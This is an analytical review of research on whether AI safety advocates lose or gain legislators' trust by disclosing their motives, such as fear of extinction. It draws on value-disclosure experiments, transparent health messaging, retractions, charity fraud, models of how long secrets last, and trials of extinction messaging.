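For *Values in environmental research* (2017), Elliott, McCright and colleagues ran two online experiments in the United States, with 494 and 482 people, about bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical in plastics that some scientists suspect of harming health. Participants saw the last slide of a talk by an invented Dr. Spence. In some versions, the slide named either economic growth or public health as a top national priority, and in others it named neither. In the first experiment, Dr. Spence concluded either that BPA harms people or that it doesn't. In the second, he recommended either stricter or looser regulation. The table shows how much stating a value changed trust on a 7-point scale, compared with stating none.

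| What Dr. Spence did | Stated economic growth | Stated public health |
|---|---|---|
| Judged whether BPA is harmful | −0.89 | −0.46 |
| Recommended a policy | −1.05 | −0.27 (not significant) |

No group of participants trusted the scientist significantly more for stating a value, including those who shared it. Among people who cared most about public health, he lost 0.92 points of trust when he stated that value and then found BPA harmful, but only 0.06 points when he stated it and then called for stricter regulation. People may accept a scientist's values in his policy advice but resent them in his reading of the evidence. This is a problem for advocates, who usually give legislators both.

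Scientists whose conclusions went against their stated values often lost no trust. An advocate might likewise keep the legislator's trust by telling him that a frightening new study about AI is badly designed, since he would expect her to welcome the study. But these comparisons come from subgroups of 67 to 171 people, split again between three versions of the slide, and Elliott and colleagues call their results exploratory.

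The main result did not replicate. Hicks and Lobato (2022), in *Values disclosures and trust in science*, repeated the first experiment with 988 US adults in October 2021. Dr. Spence's trustworthiness rating averaged 4.94 when he stated a value and 5.05 when he didn't. The difference was less than a tenth of a standard deviation and could easily be chance. With a sample this large, it is unlikely that stating a value reduced his trustworthiness rating by more than about 0.3 points.

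Hicks and Lobato reanalyzed the original data with their own statistical method and still found a penalty, so the difference in methods doesn't explain the disagreement. They suggest that the COVID-19 pandemic may have accustomed people to hearing scientists talk about protecting public health. Their sample also had more than twice as many liberals as conservatives, although the original sample leaned liberal too.

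Which value the scientist disclosed still mattered. A scientist who put public health first scored about 0.6 points higher than one who put economic growth first, whatever the participant's own priority. Since the two averaged 4.94, the one who favored public health probably scored slightly above the scientist who disclosed no value, and the one who favored growth clearly below. The near-zero average effect may therefore combine a small gain from disclosing one value with a loss from disclosing the other.

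An advocate who says "I think safety should come before speed" is expressing a value close to the public health one, and this evidence suggests that saying so would do her little or no harm. More recent work supports this. In *Value-Based Narratives Foster Trust in Scientists and Communication Behaviors* (2025), American adults read a medical scientist's first-person account of the values behind their work on AI technology, which increased trust in scientists. But most people presumably approve of a medical scientist's reasons for wanting better medicine, so the result may not extend to motives that an audience finds strange.

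### Scientists who campaign for a policy

Many scientists fear that they will lose credibility if they campaign at all. Jacobs's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* describes how John Kotcher and colleagues tested this on 1,235 Americans. Participants read a short biography of a fictional Dr. Wilson, who was either a climate scientist or a television meteorologist, and then one of six Facebook posts. The mildest post reported a rise in carbon dioxide. Another described the risks, a third discussed the pros and cons of two policies, and a fourth urged action without specifying any. The last two each called for a specific policy, either limits on power plants' carbon emissions or more nuclear power plants.

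Only the nuclear post lowered Dr. Wilson's credibility, and the drop was slight, according to the earth science magazine Eos. Kotcher and colleagues suggest that readers may have suspected him of using climate change as an excuse to expand nuclear power. An AI company's lobbyist could similarly tell the legislator that an advocate who talks about fraud is using it as an excuse to slow AI down. IFLScience also quotes a more ordinary explanation from the researchers, that people who wrongly believe nuclear power is a major cause of climate change would conclude that Dr. Wilson didn't know his subject. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

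One of Kotcher's co-authors adds in The Conversation that conservatives found Dr. Wilson less credible whether or not he advocated anything. A legislator who distrusts the whole subject of AI risk may likewise rate an advocate low, however carefully she chooses her words.

Several of the same researchers then tested other topics. In *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) had 2,453 Americans read a newspaper opinion piece in which Dr. Wilson discussed flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. In some versions he only gave information, and in others he also made either a mild proposal or a controversial one. For flu, for example, the mild proposal was a law requiring hand-washing signs, and the controversial one was a law requiring everyone to get a yearly flu shot.

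According to Beall and colleagues' *Correction* (2019), proposing compulsory flu shots lowered a scientist's credibility by 0.38 points on an 8-point scale, or about 0.27 standard deviations. None of the other controversial proposals significantly reduced it, and the one about severe weather raised it by 0.26. Mild proposals about severe weather and climate change each raised it by about 0.3. An advocate therefore has little reason to hide that she wants a law, as long as the law doesn't offend her listener.

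Readers didn't seem to hold an intention to persuade against Dr. Wilson either. Those who thought he wanted to persuade the public found him slightly more credible on flu and climate change, and no less credible on the other two topics. Those who thought he wanted personal gain found him less credible on all four. These are correlations, so people may have guessed at worse motives because they already disliked him. Even so, they fit an earlier experiment by Rabinovich, Morton and Birney. As Beall and colleagues describe it, a persuasive message increased trust in climate scientists among people who had been led to expect persuasion, and reduced it among people who expected plain information.

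Legislators expect an advocate to argue for something, so she may lose some of their trust if she presents herself as a neutral expert. This makes it easier for her to admit that she has come to persuade them, but not necessarily to tell them what she is afraid of.

### Health messages that admit drawbacks

Vaccine campaigns show more directly how a speaker can gain trust but fail to persuade. Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021), in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, tested the effects of health messages that openly describe a vaccine's drawbacks. Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* reports more than 13,000 participants, half of them Danes and half Americans. Openness made people less willing to accept the vaccine but increased their trust in health authorities.

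Petersen's explanation is that vague messages leave people feeling misled. In Medical Xpress' version of the announcement (2021), he argues that openness is worth the immediate loss because authorities will need the public's trust again, for instance for revaccination. That prediction is reasonable, but the experiments didn't follow participants into a later health crisis to test it.

Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, ran a similar comparison in the United Kingdom. They rewrote official persuasive texts as balanced versions that covered risks as well as benefits, stated uncertainties and the quality of the evidence, and corrected likely misunderstandings. In April 2021, 1,959 unvaccinated adults read one of the two texts about COVID-19 vaccines. Another 1,034 adults read one of two texts about building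 a nuclear power plant. All ratings are on 7-point scales.

| Topic and rating | Persuasive text | Balanced text | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines, trust in the information | 5.28 | 5.39 | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Vaccines, trust in its producers | 5.16 | 5.28 | 0.09 (not significant) |
| Nuclear plant, trust in the information | 4.70 | 4.92 | 0.17 |
| Nuclear plant, trust in its producers | 4.35 | 4.63 | 0.20 |

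People who read the persuasive text about nuclear power supported the plant significantly more than those who read the balanced one, even though they trusted their text less. The two vaccine texts led to similar intentions to get vaccinated. Every participant read a text, so the nuclear result could mean that the persuasive text increased support, that the balanced one reduced it, or both.

The balanced text increased trust most among doubters. On both topics, people with neutral or negative views trusted it more than the persuasive text. Only the participants most enthusiastic about vaccines, about 14%, trusted the persuasive text slightly more. Altenmüller and colleagues found nearly the opposite, in that unsympathetic people reacted worst to candor.

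The results probably differ because the speakers admitted different things. Doubters already believe that vaccines have side effects, so when a vaccine text mentions them, they can take it as a sign that the writer is being fair. A researcher who mentions being vegan gives readers a reason to suspect bias. An advocate could probably improve a legislator's trust by telling him what a testing law would cost companies and how uncertain her fraud figures are, without mentioning extinction. If he finds the idea of extinction absurd, telling him about it would give him a reason to suspect bias, as with the vegan researcher.

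Some people say they became more suspicious because they felt officials had kept things from them. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* surveyed 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more skeptical of vaccines in general. Of these, about 61% felt that key information was missing, but about 91% blamed communication they couldn't understand. People who already distrust vaccines may blame officials for doubts they would have had anyway.

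### Warnings that advice may change

Health authorities also had to decide whether to admit that they might turn out to be wrong. Early in the pandemic, for instance, American officials advised the public against wearing masks, and later they recommended them. Gretton, Meyers and colleagues (2021), in *A brief forewarning intervention overcomes negative effects of salient changes*, tested whether a warning would limit the damage from such reversals. (Their warning concerned changes in advice, unlike the warnings about persuasion in Wood and Quinn's meta-analyses.)

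In late 2020, 1,399 Americans read four short passages about COVID-19 advice. One group's passages emphasized that the advice had changed, and the other group's emphasized that it had stayed the same. Before reading the passages, half the participants read a 98-word message explaining that scientists' conclusions change as better evidence arrives, so officials who follow the science have to change their recommendations too. Afterward, all participants rated how trustworthy public health authorities were, from 1 to 7.

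| What the passages emphasized | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Advice stayed the same | 5.17 | 4.98 |
| Advice changed | 4.80 | 5.08 |

Without the warning, reminders of changed advice lowered trust by 0.37 points, about a quarter of a standard deviation. The warning prevented any measurable loss of trust, and it had the same effect on ratings of the authorities' expertise.

The warning may have done some harm when the advice hadn't changed. Trust was 0.19 points lower in that case, which could be chance, but ratings of expertise also fell, from 5.30 to 5.01, and Gretton and colleagues treat that drop as real. Taken at face value, the trust ratings imply that a warning raises trust by 0.28 points if the advice changes and lowers it by 0.19 if it doesn't, so a warning would be worth giving whenever the chance of a change is above about 40%. An advocate deciding whether to disclose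 a motive faces the same kind of choice, except that the uncertain event is exposure of the motive rather than a change in advice.

The researchers gave the warning in this experiment, not the authorities, and Gretton and colleagues note that people might take the same words from an official as an excuse. A legislator might be similarly unimpressed by an advocate who defended herself in advance.

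The result applies more naturally to an advocate's estimates than to her motives. If she tells a legislator that she puts the chance of extinction at one in five and expects to revise the number as evidence comes in, he should be less troubled when she says one in ten the next year. Officials who changed their advice on masks could also point to new evidence, but an advocate who speaks only of fraud in March and of extinction in October has no new evidence to explain why her reasons changed.

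### Admitting an alarming belief

Some evidence suggests that reaching an alarming conclusion can make a scientist seem more trustworthy. In the replication by Hicks and Lobato, participants rated Dr. Spence's trustworthiness at 5.47 on average when he concluded that BPA harms people and 4.48 when he concluded that it doesn't. The difference, about 0.8 standard deviations, was much larger than the effect of anything he said about his values. Elliott and colleagues had found a similar gap. People may think that a scientist who warns them about a product is on their side, or suspect that one who calls it safe works for the manufacturer.

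If legislators react this way to warnings about AI, an advocate could gain trust by admitting that she fears the technology. But participants had just read that BPA was suspected of posing health risks, so Dr. Spence's warning was hardly a surprise. A harmful chemical is also a more familiar danger than human extinction. Wood suspected that an unwelcome position stops earning a speaker credit beyond some point, and a fear of extinction may be beyond it.

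Many participants disliked nuclear power plants and compulsory flu shots, and Dr. Wilson lost some credibility by supporting them. But these were policies he supported, not private reasons for supporting something else. None of these scientists combined a mild proposal with a startling belief, as an advocate does when she wants a modest testing law because she fears extinction.

There is reasonable evidence that stating a widely shared value seems to do an advocate little harm, and that the effect of admitting an interest depends on the audience and, for financial interests, on how advisers and listeners react to the disclosure. The effect of admitting that she fears extinction is still a guess, apart from what the few tests of extinction messages can add. Altenmüller and colleagues' results suggest that it would depend on whether the legislator already takes the danger seriously, but a vegan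 studying attitudes to vegans is a distant comparison. Researchers could run a closer test by giving legislative staff a page of fraud figures from an AI safety advocate and adding a sentence about extinction for half the staff.

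## Records of real disclosures and exposures

Scientists, investors and donors can hold what they learn about someone against that person for years, and their reactions show up in citations, share prices and donations. But people weren't randomly assigned to confess or get caught, as they would be in an experiment, so the two groups may have fared differently for other reasons. Nearly all of these records also concern errors or fraud rather than motives.

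### Retracted scientific papers

A journal can retract, or publicly withdraw, a paper that contains a serious error or faked results. *The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) examined how a retraction affects other work by the retracted paper's authors. Lu and colleagues found 1,423 retractions in the Web of Science, a database of scientific articles. In 312 cases (21.9%), the authors had reported the error to the journal themselves. Lu and colleagues excluded authors with more than one retraction and traced 45,039 earlier, unretracted papers by 1,737 authors.

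Papers usually get fewer citations as they age, so comparing citations before and after a retraction would exaggerate the loss. Lu and colleagues therefore matched each earlier paper with two controls from the same field and year whose citations had followed almost the same path until the retraction. One control had slightly more citations and the other slightly fewer. For example, if a paper and its controls each got 10 citations a year before the retraction, and the paper then gets 8 while the controls get 9, the retraction has reduced the paper's citations by about 11%, and the rest of the drop is ordinary aging.

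| Change in yearly citations compared with controls | Authors reported the error | Authors did not report it |
|---|---|---|
| The retracted paper, five or more years later | −86.2% | −81.5% |
| Earlier papers, first two years | No significant loss | −4.7% |
| Earlier papers, five or more years later | No significant loss | −12.5% |

Confessing did not save the retracted paper, but authors who confessed seem to have kept their credibility for their other work. If disclosure worked the same way for an advocate, a legislator might still dismiss her warnings about extinction but rely on her fraud figures.

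Authors who didn't report the error lost an average of 6.9% of citations to each earlier paper. That is about 0.09 citations a year per paper, but a typical author had 26 earlier papers, so the combined loss was about 2.4 citations a year. The retracted paper itself lost about 2.9 a year. Papers published up to ten years before the retraction lost citations, as did papers with only an indirect citation link to the retracted one.

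The loss also grew over time, whereas the sleeper effect predicts a recovery. A retraction notice stays attached to the paper, so scientists have a permanent reminder, much as the advocate's old essay stays online. However, an author who loses a job or collaborators after a retraction has fewer chances to promote older work, which could reduce citations even if distrust had not grown.

The matched controls approximate what happens when a scientist stays silent and is not exposed, because they show how a paper fares when its author has had no retraction. Read that way, the results suggest that scientists who disclosed fared no worse than if they had stayed silent, while those who were exposed fared much worse. The CDC experiment on AI use produced the same pattern.

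### Authors who report themselves

The controls show what would probably have happened without a retraction, but not what would have happened to the self-reporting authors if someone else had found their errors. Authors who made an honest mistake have less to fear from reporting it than authors who invented their data, so honest mistakes were probably more common among the self-reporting authors than among those whose errors were found by others.

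An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 100 retracted papers include 60 honest mistakes and 40 fabrications. Half of the authors who made honest mistakes report themselves, and none of the fabricators do. Other scientists forgive every honest mistake, whoever reveals it, but cut their citations to a fabricator's earlier work by 15%. The 30 authors who reported themselves then lose nothing, while the other 70 lose an average of 8.6%. Self-reporting made no difference to anyone in this example, yet the gap between the two groups is bigger than the real average loss of 6.9%.

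Lu and colleagues acknowledge that self-reported errors may be more innocent or easier to explain. They also suggest that scientists may reward people for correcting themselves, since citations to self-reporting authors' earlier work rose slightly at first, if they changed at all. A fairer test would compare honest mistakes that authors reported with honest mistakes that others found.

The advocate's fear of extinction is the same whether she discloses it or a lobbyist exposes it. She therefore gains only from whatever part of the gap between real disclosures and exposures comes from confessing itself, not from the part that exists because the people who confessed had less damaging things to reveal.

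### Companies that correct their accounts

A company restates its accounts when it admits that figures it published were wrong. Palmrose, Richardson and Scholz (2004), in *Determinants of market reactions to restatement announcements*, examined 403 restatements from 1995 to 1999 and found that the companies' share returns over two days averaged about 9 percentage points below what general market movements would predict.

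Prices fell further when the restatement involved fraud, affected more accounts or reduced reported income. Gondhalekar, Joshi and McKendall (2012), in *Short- and Long-Term Share Price Reaction to Announcements of Financial Restatements*, found that returns also differed depending on whether the correction was prompted by the company, its auditor or the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US regulator of financial markets. Returns differed between first-time and repeat offenders as well.

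Such differences don't isolate the effect of confessing, because an auditor or regulator is more likely to step in when managers have resisted a correction, and managers have most reason to resist when the error is large or deliberate. The 9% fall in price is also only partly a loss of trust. Investors who learn that a company earned less than it reported should pay less for its shares even if they think its managers are honest. An advocate who discloses her motive doesn't change the fraud figures, so the fall in price probably overstates what she would lose.

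### Charities that report fraud

Charities resemble advocacy groups more closely, because donors rarely see the results of their gifts and have to rely on the organization's account of them. As *Call Me Maybe?* (2026) explains, American nonprofits must report significant thefts and other diversions of assets on their yearly tax filing, Form 990. The filing becomes public after a delay, so managers can choose to disclose a diversion earlier.

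Harris, Petrovits and Yetman (2018) used these records to compare charities that had suffered fraud. They found that charities that voluntarily disclosed the fraud suffered less financial damage, according to *Does voluntary disclosure matter when nonprofit organizations violate stakeholder trust?* (Willems and Faulk, 2019). Willems and Faulk doubt that this shows donors rewarding candor, because many donors may not have known about the fraud or the disclosure, and a charity's income could fall for other reasons, such as staff disruption.

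In tests of this idea, American adults imagined that they had given $100 the year before to an invented charity called EarthLove, then said how much they would give this year. The table shows the averages from the first two experiments, which had 298 and 214 participants.

| What participants read | Fraud by three board members | Misuse of resources by one employee |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about fraud | $94 | $107 |
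| Fraud, but nothing about who revealed it | $58 | $80 |
| The charity revealed it | $76 | $100 |
| A newspaper revealed it | $59 | $67 |
| Both revealed it | $76 | $55 |

Donors offered about $16 more in one experiment and $33 more in the other when the charity disclosed the fraud itself than when a newspaper exposed it. But each group had only 40 to 60 people and their answers varied widely, so either difference could be due to chance. The two experiments also gave contradictory results for cases where both the charity and the newspaper revealed the fraud. Willems and Faulk then ran a third experiment with 2,371 people and concluded from all three that disclosure has little or no effect on donations.

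This is a reason to be cautious about the tax records. Real charities that disclosed fraud may have done better because they were better run, or because their frauds were smaller. It also fits the findings on sponsorship labels and corporate confessions, where a speaker's honesty could change what people thought without changing what they did. The third experiment measured trust as well as donations, which makes it one of the better designs for separating effects on opinion from effects on behavior.

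Publicity seems to make a clearer difference. *Spreading the News* (2023) reports that real donations fell after a diversion of assets and fell more when the media covered it. Few donors read tax forms, so a fraud that appears only on Form 990 is more like a secret than a confession. Mentioning extinction on page 40 of an organization's annual report is much like that. The legislator probably won't give the advocate credit for disclosing it, and a lobbyist can still surprise him with it.

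### Damage to other organizations

A legislator who learns that one AI safety advocate hid her motive may suspect other advocates of hiding theirs. The evidence that distrust spreads between nonprofits is mixed. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Donor Anger at Sexual Harassment Hurts Charities Even Where Abuse Didn't Happen* describes a report by the charity evaluator Give.org, based on surveys of donors and nonprofit workers. According to the headline, donors' anger also hurt charities where no abuse had happened.

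The survey also suggests that outsiders may underestimate how common sexual harassment is at nonprofits. Just under 16% of American respondents thought it was widespread there, while 52% of nonprofit workers knew of at least one incident. A scandal at one charity could therefore teach donors something true about others, so it isn't necessarily unfair for distrust to spread. The same would apply to AI safety groups if several of them hid the same concern.

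Longer records are more reassuring. *No Global Crisis of Trust* tracked public trust in nonprofits in several countries to test the common claim that recent scandals had caused a general crisis, and found no global crisis.

These findings are compatible. People who have just thought about a scandal may say they will give less to every charity, then forget about it by the time they next donate. A national average can also hide serious harm to the few organizations that most resemble the guilty one. A legislator who has met two AI safety advocates has only one counterexample if the other misbehaves, far fewer than a donor who knows of fifty charities.

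For this reason, the spread of distrust is probably a bigger problem for AI safety groups than the figures for all nonprofits suggest. It also means that hiding her motive could make sense for an advocate even when it is bad for the movement as a whole. She gets most of the benefit of a smoother meeting, but other advocates suffer part of the harm if someone exposes her.

### How long a secret lasts

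Whether hiding a motive helps an advocate depends on how likely it is to come out. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) estimated this likelihood with a model of secrets that many people share. He wanted to show that a faked moon landing or a hidden cure for cancer would have come to light long ago.

The model assumes that each person who knows the secret has the same small chance, *p*, of revealing it in any year, on purpose or by accident. It also assumes that a single leak is enough to expose it. If *N* people know, the chance that none of them leaks in a year is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

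φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Grimes treats φ as the rate at which leaks occur. For a group of constant size, the chance that the secret has come out after *t* years is then

L = 1 − e^(−tφ)

To estimate *p*, he used three real cases and assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did:

- Edward Snowden revealed PRISM, an internet surveillance program of the US National Security Agency (NSA), after about 6 years. Grimes counted all 30,000 NSA employees as sharing the secret, which gives *p* = 0.00000409, or about 1 in 245,000 per year.
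- In the Tuskegee study, US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated. Grimes counted 6,700 people over 25 years, which gives almost the same *p*.
- Frederic Whitehurst revealed that the FBI's forensic laboratory was producing unreliable evidence. With 500 people over 6 years, *p* is 0.000245, about 60 times higher.

Suppose 300 people in AI safety organizations know about a private agreement to talk to legislators about fraud rather than extinction, because extinction puts legislators off. With the lowest *p*, the chance of a leak is φ = 0.0012 per year, and the chance of one within ten years is 1 − e^(−0.012), or 1.2%. With the highest *p*, the ten-year chance is 51%. The table gives the ten-year chance for groups of different sizes.

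| People who know | Lowest *p* | Highest *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.1% | 7% |
| 300 | 1.2% | 51% |
| 3,000 | 11% | 99% |

The table supports the common-sense view that secrets are harder to keep in larger groups. It is much less useful for deciding what to do, because an advocate who believed the first column would decide very differently from one who believed the second.

#### Groups that grow

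The original formula gives the wrong answer when a group changes size. nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment on the journal's website, pointed this out three days after publication, and Grimes's correction followed in March. The corrected version adds up the risk over time:

L = 1 − e^(−∫φ(s)ds), with the integral running from 0 to t

If the group sharing the agreement grew steadily from 30 people to 300 over ten years, the highest *p* would give a 33% chance of exposure. Putting the final size into the original formula gives 51%, because that formula counts all 300 people as having known from the start. The correction doesn't affect Grimes's main results, which assumed groups of constant size.

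#### Headcounts and ignored leaks

Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, argues that Grimes's headcounts have little to do with how many people actually knew. Most NSA employees presumably didn't know about PRISM. If only 300 did, *p* would be 100 times higher. Grimes deliberately chose large headcounts to keep *p* low and give conspirators the benefit of the doubt. But he also counted all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak as conspirators in a faked moon landing, and calculated that the chance of exposure would pass 95% in 3.7 years. Hagen thinks a few hundred people might have been enough to fake it. With 300 people and the same *p*, the model would take more than 2,400 years to reach 95%.

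Grimes pairs a low *p* with an inflated headcount. An advocate who combines that *p* with the exact number of colleagues who share a secret will greatly underestimate the chance of exposure.

Hagen also disputes the assumption that one leak is enough. Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, said in 2006 that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Two NSA employees also raised concerns about surveillance, but little changed until Snowden produced documents. Researchers published results from the Tuskegee study in medical journals while it was still going on. Peter Buxtun, who finally exposed the study, tried several times before anyone paid attention.

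Of the three cases, Tuskegee is the most like the advocate's. Her signed essay is already public, even though the legislator hasn't seen it, so a lobbyist needs no leak and no proof beyond her signature. A private agreement about what to tell legislators is more like PRISM, because an insider would have to reveal it. Grimes left out discovery by outsiders, so his model applies to the agreement but hardly at all to the essay.

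The timing assumption also fits an advocate poorly. In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021), Grimes describes the process as memoryless, so a secret's age doesn't affect its chance of coming out next year. But an opponent's interest in an advocate's past rises sharply when her bill is about to pass, so ten years without exposure may show only that nobody had a reason to search.

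### Secrets that nobody discovered

Grimes fitted his model only to secrets that came out. Skepchick's *No, Scientists Didn’t Disprove Conspiracy Theories with Math* compares this to studying only the toupees people notice, which are bound to be the bad ones.

Suppose that 100 organizations each have a secret and that 10 of the secrets come out within ten years, after five years on average. A researcher who can find only those 10 might conclude that secrets last about five years, even though 90 of the 100 lasted more than ten.

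Grimes accepts that this could make his estimate of *p* too high. But he thinks the true value is probably even higher than his estimate, since even small conspiracies such as Watergate came out quickly. Watergate has the same problem as his other cases, because it was also exposed. His inflated headcounts make his estimate too low and his choice of cases makes it too high, and nobody knows which error is larger. Ross adds in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that arguments of this kind can't rule out small groups that never need to recruit anyone. An advocate who has told only two friends about her main worry, and written nothing down, might well keep it private for the rest of her career.

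Undiscovered cases also distort the records of how much harm exposure does. Journalists and opponents are more likely to pursue a secret that will embarrass someone, so the known cases probably overrepresent damaging ones. If a legislator comes across an advocate's essay, isn't bothered by it and never mentions it, no researcher will count it as an exposure. The recorded harm may therefore be greater than the harm from a typical discovery.

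A researcher could avoid some of these problems by choosing cases before their outcomes were known. The researcher could list every group that testified on a set of bills in one year, compare each group's testimony with its earlier publications, and then follow all the groups for ten years. Because the list would include groups that were never exposed, the study could estimate how often exposure happens, at least for motives that someone had once put in writing.

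## Evidence from AI safety advocacy itself

There may be no experiment that exposed an AI safety advocate's hidden motive and then measured trust in her. The main trials of messages about AI risk instead tested which messages would get people to act. The other evidence comes from campaigners' accounts of their own lobbying, their long argument with one another about moderation, and their critics' suspicions. This evidence helps estimate what advocates lose by being candid, but it doesn't measure the harm from having a hidden motive exposed.

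### Trials of extinction messages

Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies social movements, ran a randomized trial in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults. Participants read about different harms from AI, and the researchers measured how willing they were to act. On an index comparing the harms with one another, environmental harm scored highest, at 100. Job losses scored 58, damage to relationships 38, and human extinction 14, the lowest score. These scores are not the percentages of readers who would act. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

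The organization wanted to know how to turn concern about AI into participation. Its funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, lists people's intentions and actions such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group as outcomes to measure, but not trust in the speaker.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, got a similar result in the United States with a different method. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 people, three each on jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling message in each set. Messages about jobs did best on average, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last. People aged 18 to 24 ranked existential risk somewhat higher,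 fourth of the six themes.

A forced choice like this ranks the messages but doesn't measure how well any of them works. If 40% of people would contact their representative after reading about jobs and 38% after reading about extinction, with every other theme in between, extinction could still finish last, even though an advocate would lose almost nothing by using it. The British trial is better on this point because it randomized what people read, but its index of relative scores still leaves some doubt about how well each message works.

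The two studies agree about extinction but not about jobs, which led the American ranking and scored only 58 in Britain. The studies differed in both country and method, so it is hard to say why. Neither result transfers easily to a meeting with a legislator, where the advocate needs him to believe her figures and take her next call rather than sign a petition. She also doesn't have to choose between extinction and fraud, because a candid advocate can talk about both, as the companies in Terwel's study did when they gave two reasons for carbon storage.

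Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for the weakness of extinction messages: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and have trouble engaging with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The survey didn't test these explanations. None of them involves distrust, so if they are right, someone could find an extinction message too unpleasant or remote to act on and still think the speaker honest. The low scores would then be a poor guide to how much trust advocates lose by being candid.

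The paper is also an example of strategic framing done in public. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend mobilizing people around everyday concerns such as jobs and children to create demand for laws that reduce AI's risks more broadly. They address one footnote to readers who already fear extinction. Anyone can read the plan, but a voter who sees an advertisement about children and chatbots probably won't. A lobbyist could quote the paper against any group that seemed to be following its advice, including one whose staff had never written about extinction.

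### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

The campaign group ControlAI has tried the candid approach on lawmakers, as Alfour (2026) describes in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*. It sent cold emails to British politicians and told those who agreed to meet directly about extinction and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Policy experts had warned that politicians would not be receptive, and some had advised discussing current issues instead. In little more than a year, ControlAI briefed more than 150 lawmakers, and 112 supported its campaign. Alfour also credits the campaign with two House of Lords debates in January 2026, one on extinction risk from AI and one on a possible international moratorium on superintelligence.

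If all 112 of ControlAI's supporters were briefed before they backed the campaign, about three in four of the lawmakers it briefed said yes. That rate is high, but these lawmakers had already agreed to meet a group that wanted to talk about AI. A commenter asked how many lawmakers ControlAI had approached. Suppose, for illustration, that it emailed 1,500 to get 150 meetings. Its supporters would then be about 7% of those it contacted, and nobody would know how many of the rest thought the group was odd. There was also no comparison group that received an equally good briefing about fraud.

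Supporters signed a statement that committed them to less than the briefing might suggest. According to the text quoted in the comments on *The Spectre haunting the AI Safety Community*, it begins by reporting that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have called the risk of extinction a global priority. A lawmaker can accept that these people said this without agreeing with them. The statement then says that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI.

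One critic in the comments counted only 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among the signatories. The other signatories sat in the House of Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The critic pointed out that 33 members of the Commons had signed a motion about the dangers of AI chatbots that February, so signatures on a statement critical of AI may be fairly easy to get. The critic also looked up five of the 35 and found only one who had spoken publicly about superintelligence. Alfour replied that he wasn't assessing ControlAI's impact. His point was that experts had been wrong to say politicians would refuse to hear about extinction.

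His evidence is good on that narrower point. 112 politicians took some risk of looking foolish by putting their names to a public statement that mentions extinction, so candor about it can't put off every legislator. The record doesn't show whether those lawmakers trusted ControlAI more or less than they would have trusted a group that talked only about fraud, or whether they would sacrifice anything for it.

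A European adviser who briefs ministers' advisers and senior civil servants on AI thinks the argument over framing misses the main problem. Perhaps 2% of the officials the adviser deals with have heard enough about the danger to have an opinion. Another 10% or so have mostly heard it dismissed, and the remaining 88% have never discussed it. These are one person's estimates, but they fit Alfour's observation that most lawmakers he meets haven't heard of superintelligence or extinction risk. Alfour therefore wants every policy organization to mention extinction, while the adviser thinks the number of people giving briefings matters more than which approach they choose.

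If the adviser's figures are roughly right, most legislators don't have a fixed view of people who fear extinction. An advocate who raises the subject well might do better than she expects, but if she raises it badly, she might affect how the legislator receives later advocates.

#### A suspected motive

ControlAI has itself been suspected of strategic framing. Before it focused on extinction, the group ran short campaigns on several subjects, including deepfakes (fabricated images, video or audio of real people). Alfour says these campaigns helped it get started financially. Habryka, from the 2023 debate on integrity in AI advocacy, wrote in the comments that the deepfakes campaign exaggerated the problem. He guessed that ControlAI had run it in bad faith, mainly to slow AI down.

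Alfour denied that the campaign was misleading. He said that deepfakes make fraud easier and let people create pornography of others without their consent, and that most people find this abhorrent whether or not they have heard of extinction risk. Nobody produced evidence of a concealed plan, so this was an accusation rather than an exposure. But it shows that when a group becomes candid, people may reinterpret what it said earlier. An advocate who talked about fraud last year and announces her fear of extinction this year may face the same suspicion. The suspicion here also came from someone who takes the danger seriously, so advocates can't assume that allies will overlook a hidden motive.

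### The argument over moderated language

Advocates who moderate what they say have reasons worth considering, and the most detailed account of them appears in a reply to a 2023 essay by Leahy and Gabe. The person replying had interviewed several people in or near AI policy jobs, and described how some of them campaigned for regulation by stressing that AI could help someone develop biological weapons. They believed this, but most of them were probably more worried about AI taking over, which they expected officials to find harder to accept. The reply also includes a secondhand story about someone in Washington who lost standing after admitting they feared superintelligence.

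These policy staff worried about harming other people's work as well as their own. Suppose a newcomer tells a legislator's aide about extinction, gets basic facts about Congress wrong and proposes a licensing law. The aide politely ends the meeting and jokes about it with colleagues. When an experienced group proposes almost the same law six months later, the aide already associates it with fools. At least some of the damage in this example comes from the newcomer's ignorance of Congress, which an advocate can correct without hiding her views.

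Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that people focused on existential risk sounded the alarm before there was a broad movement that could turn the public's anxiety and anger into politics. It links this to a violent attack that AI safety groups condemned and some other opponents of AI celebrated. Whether or not that link is right, candor could frighten people who have no constructive way to respond, and trust ratings would not measure that harm.

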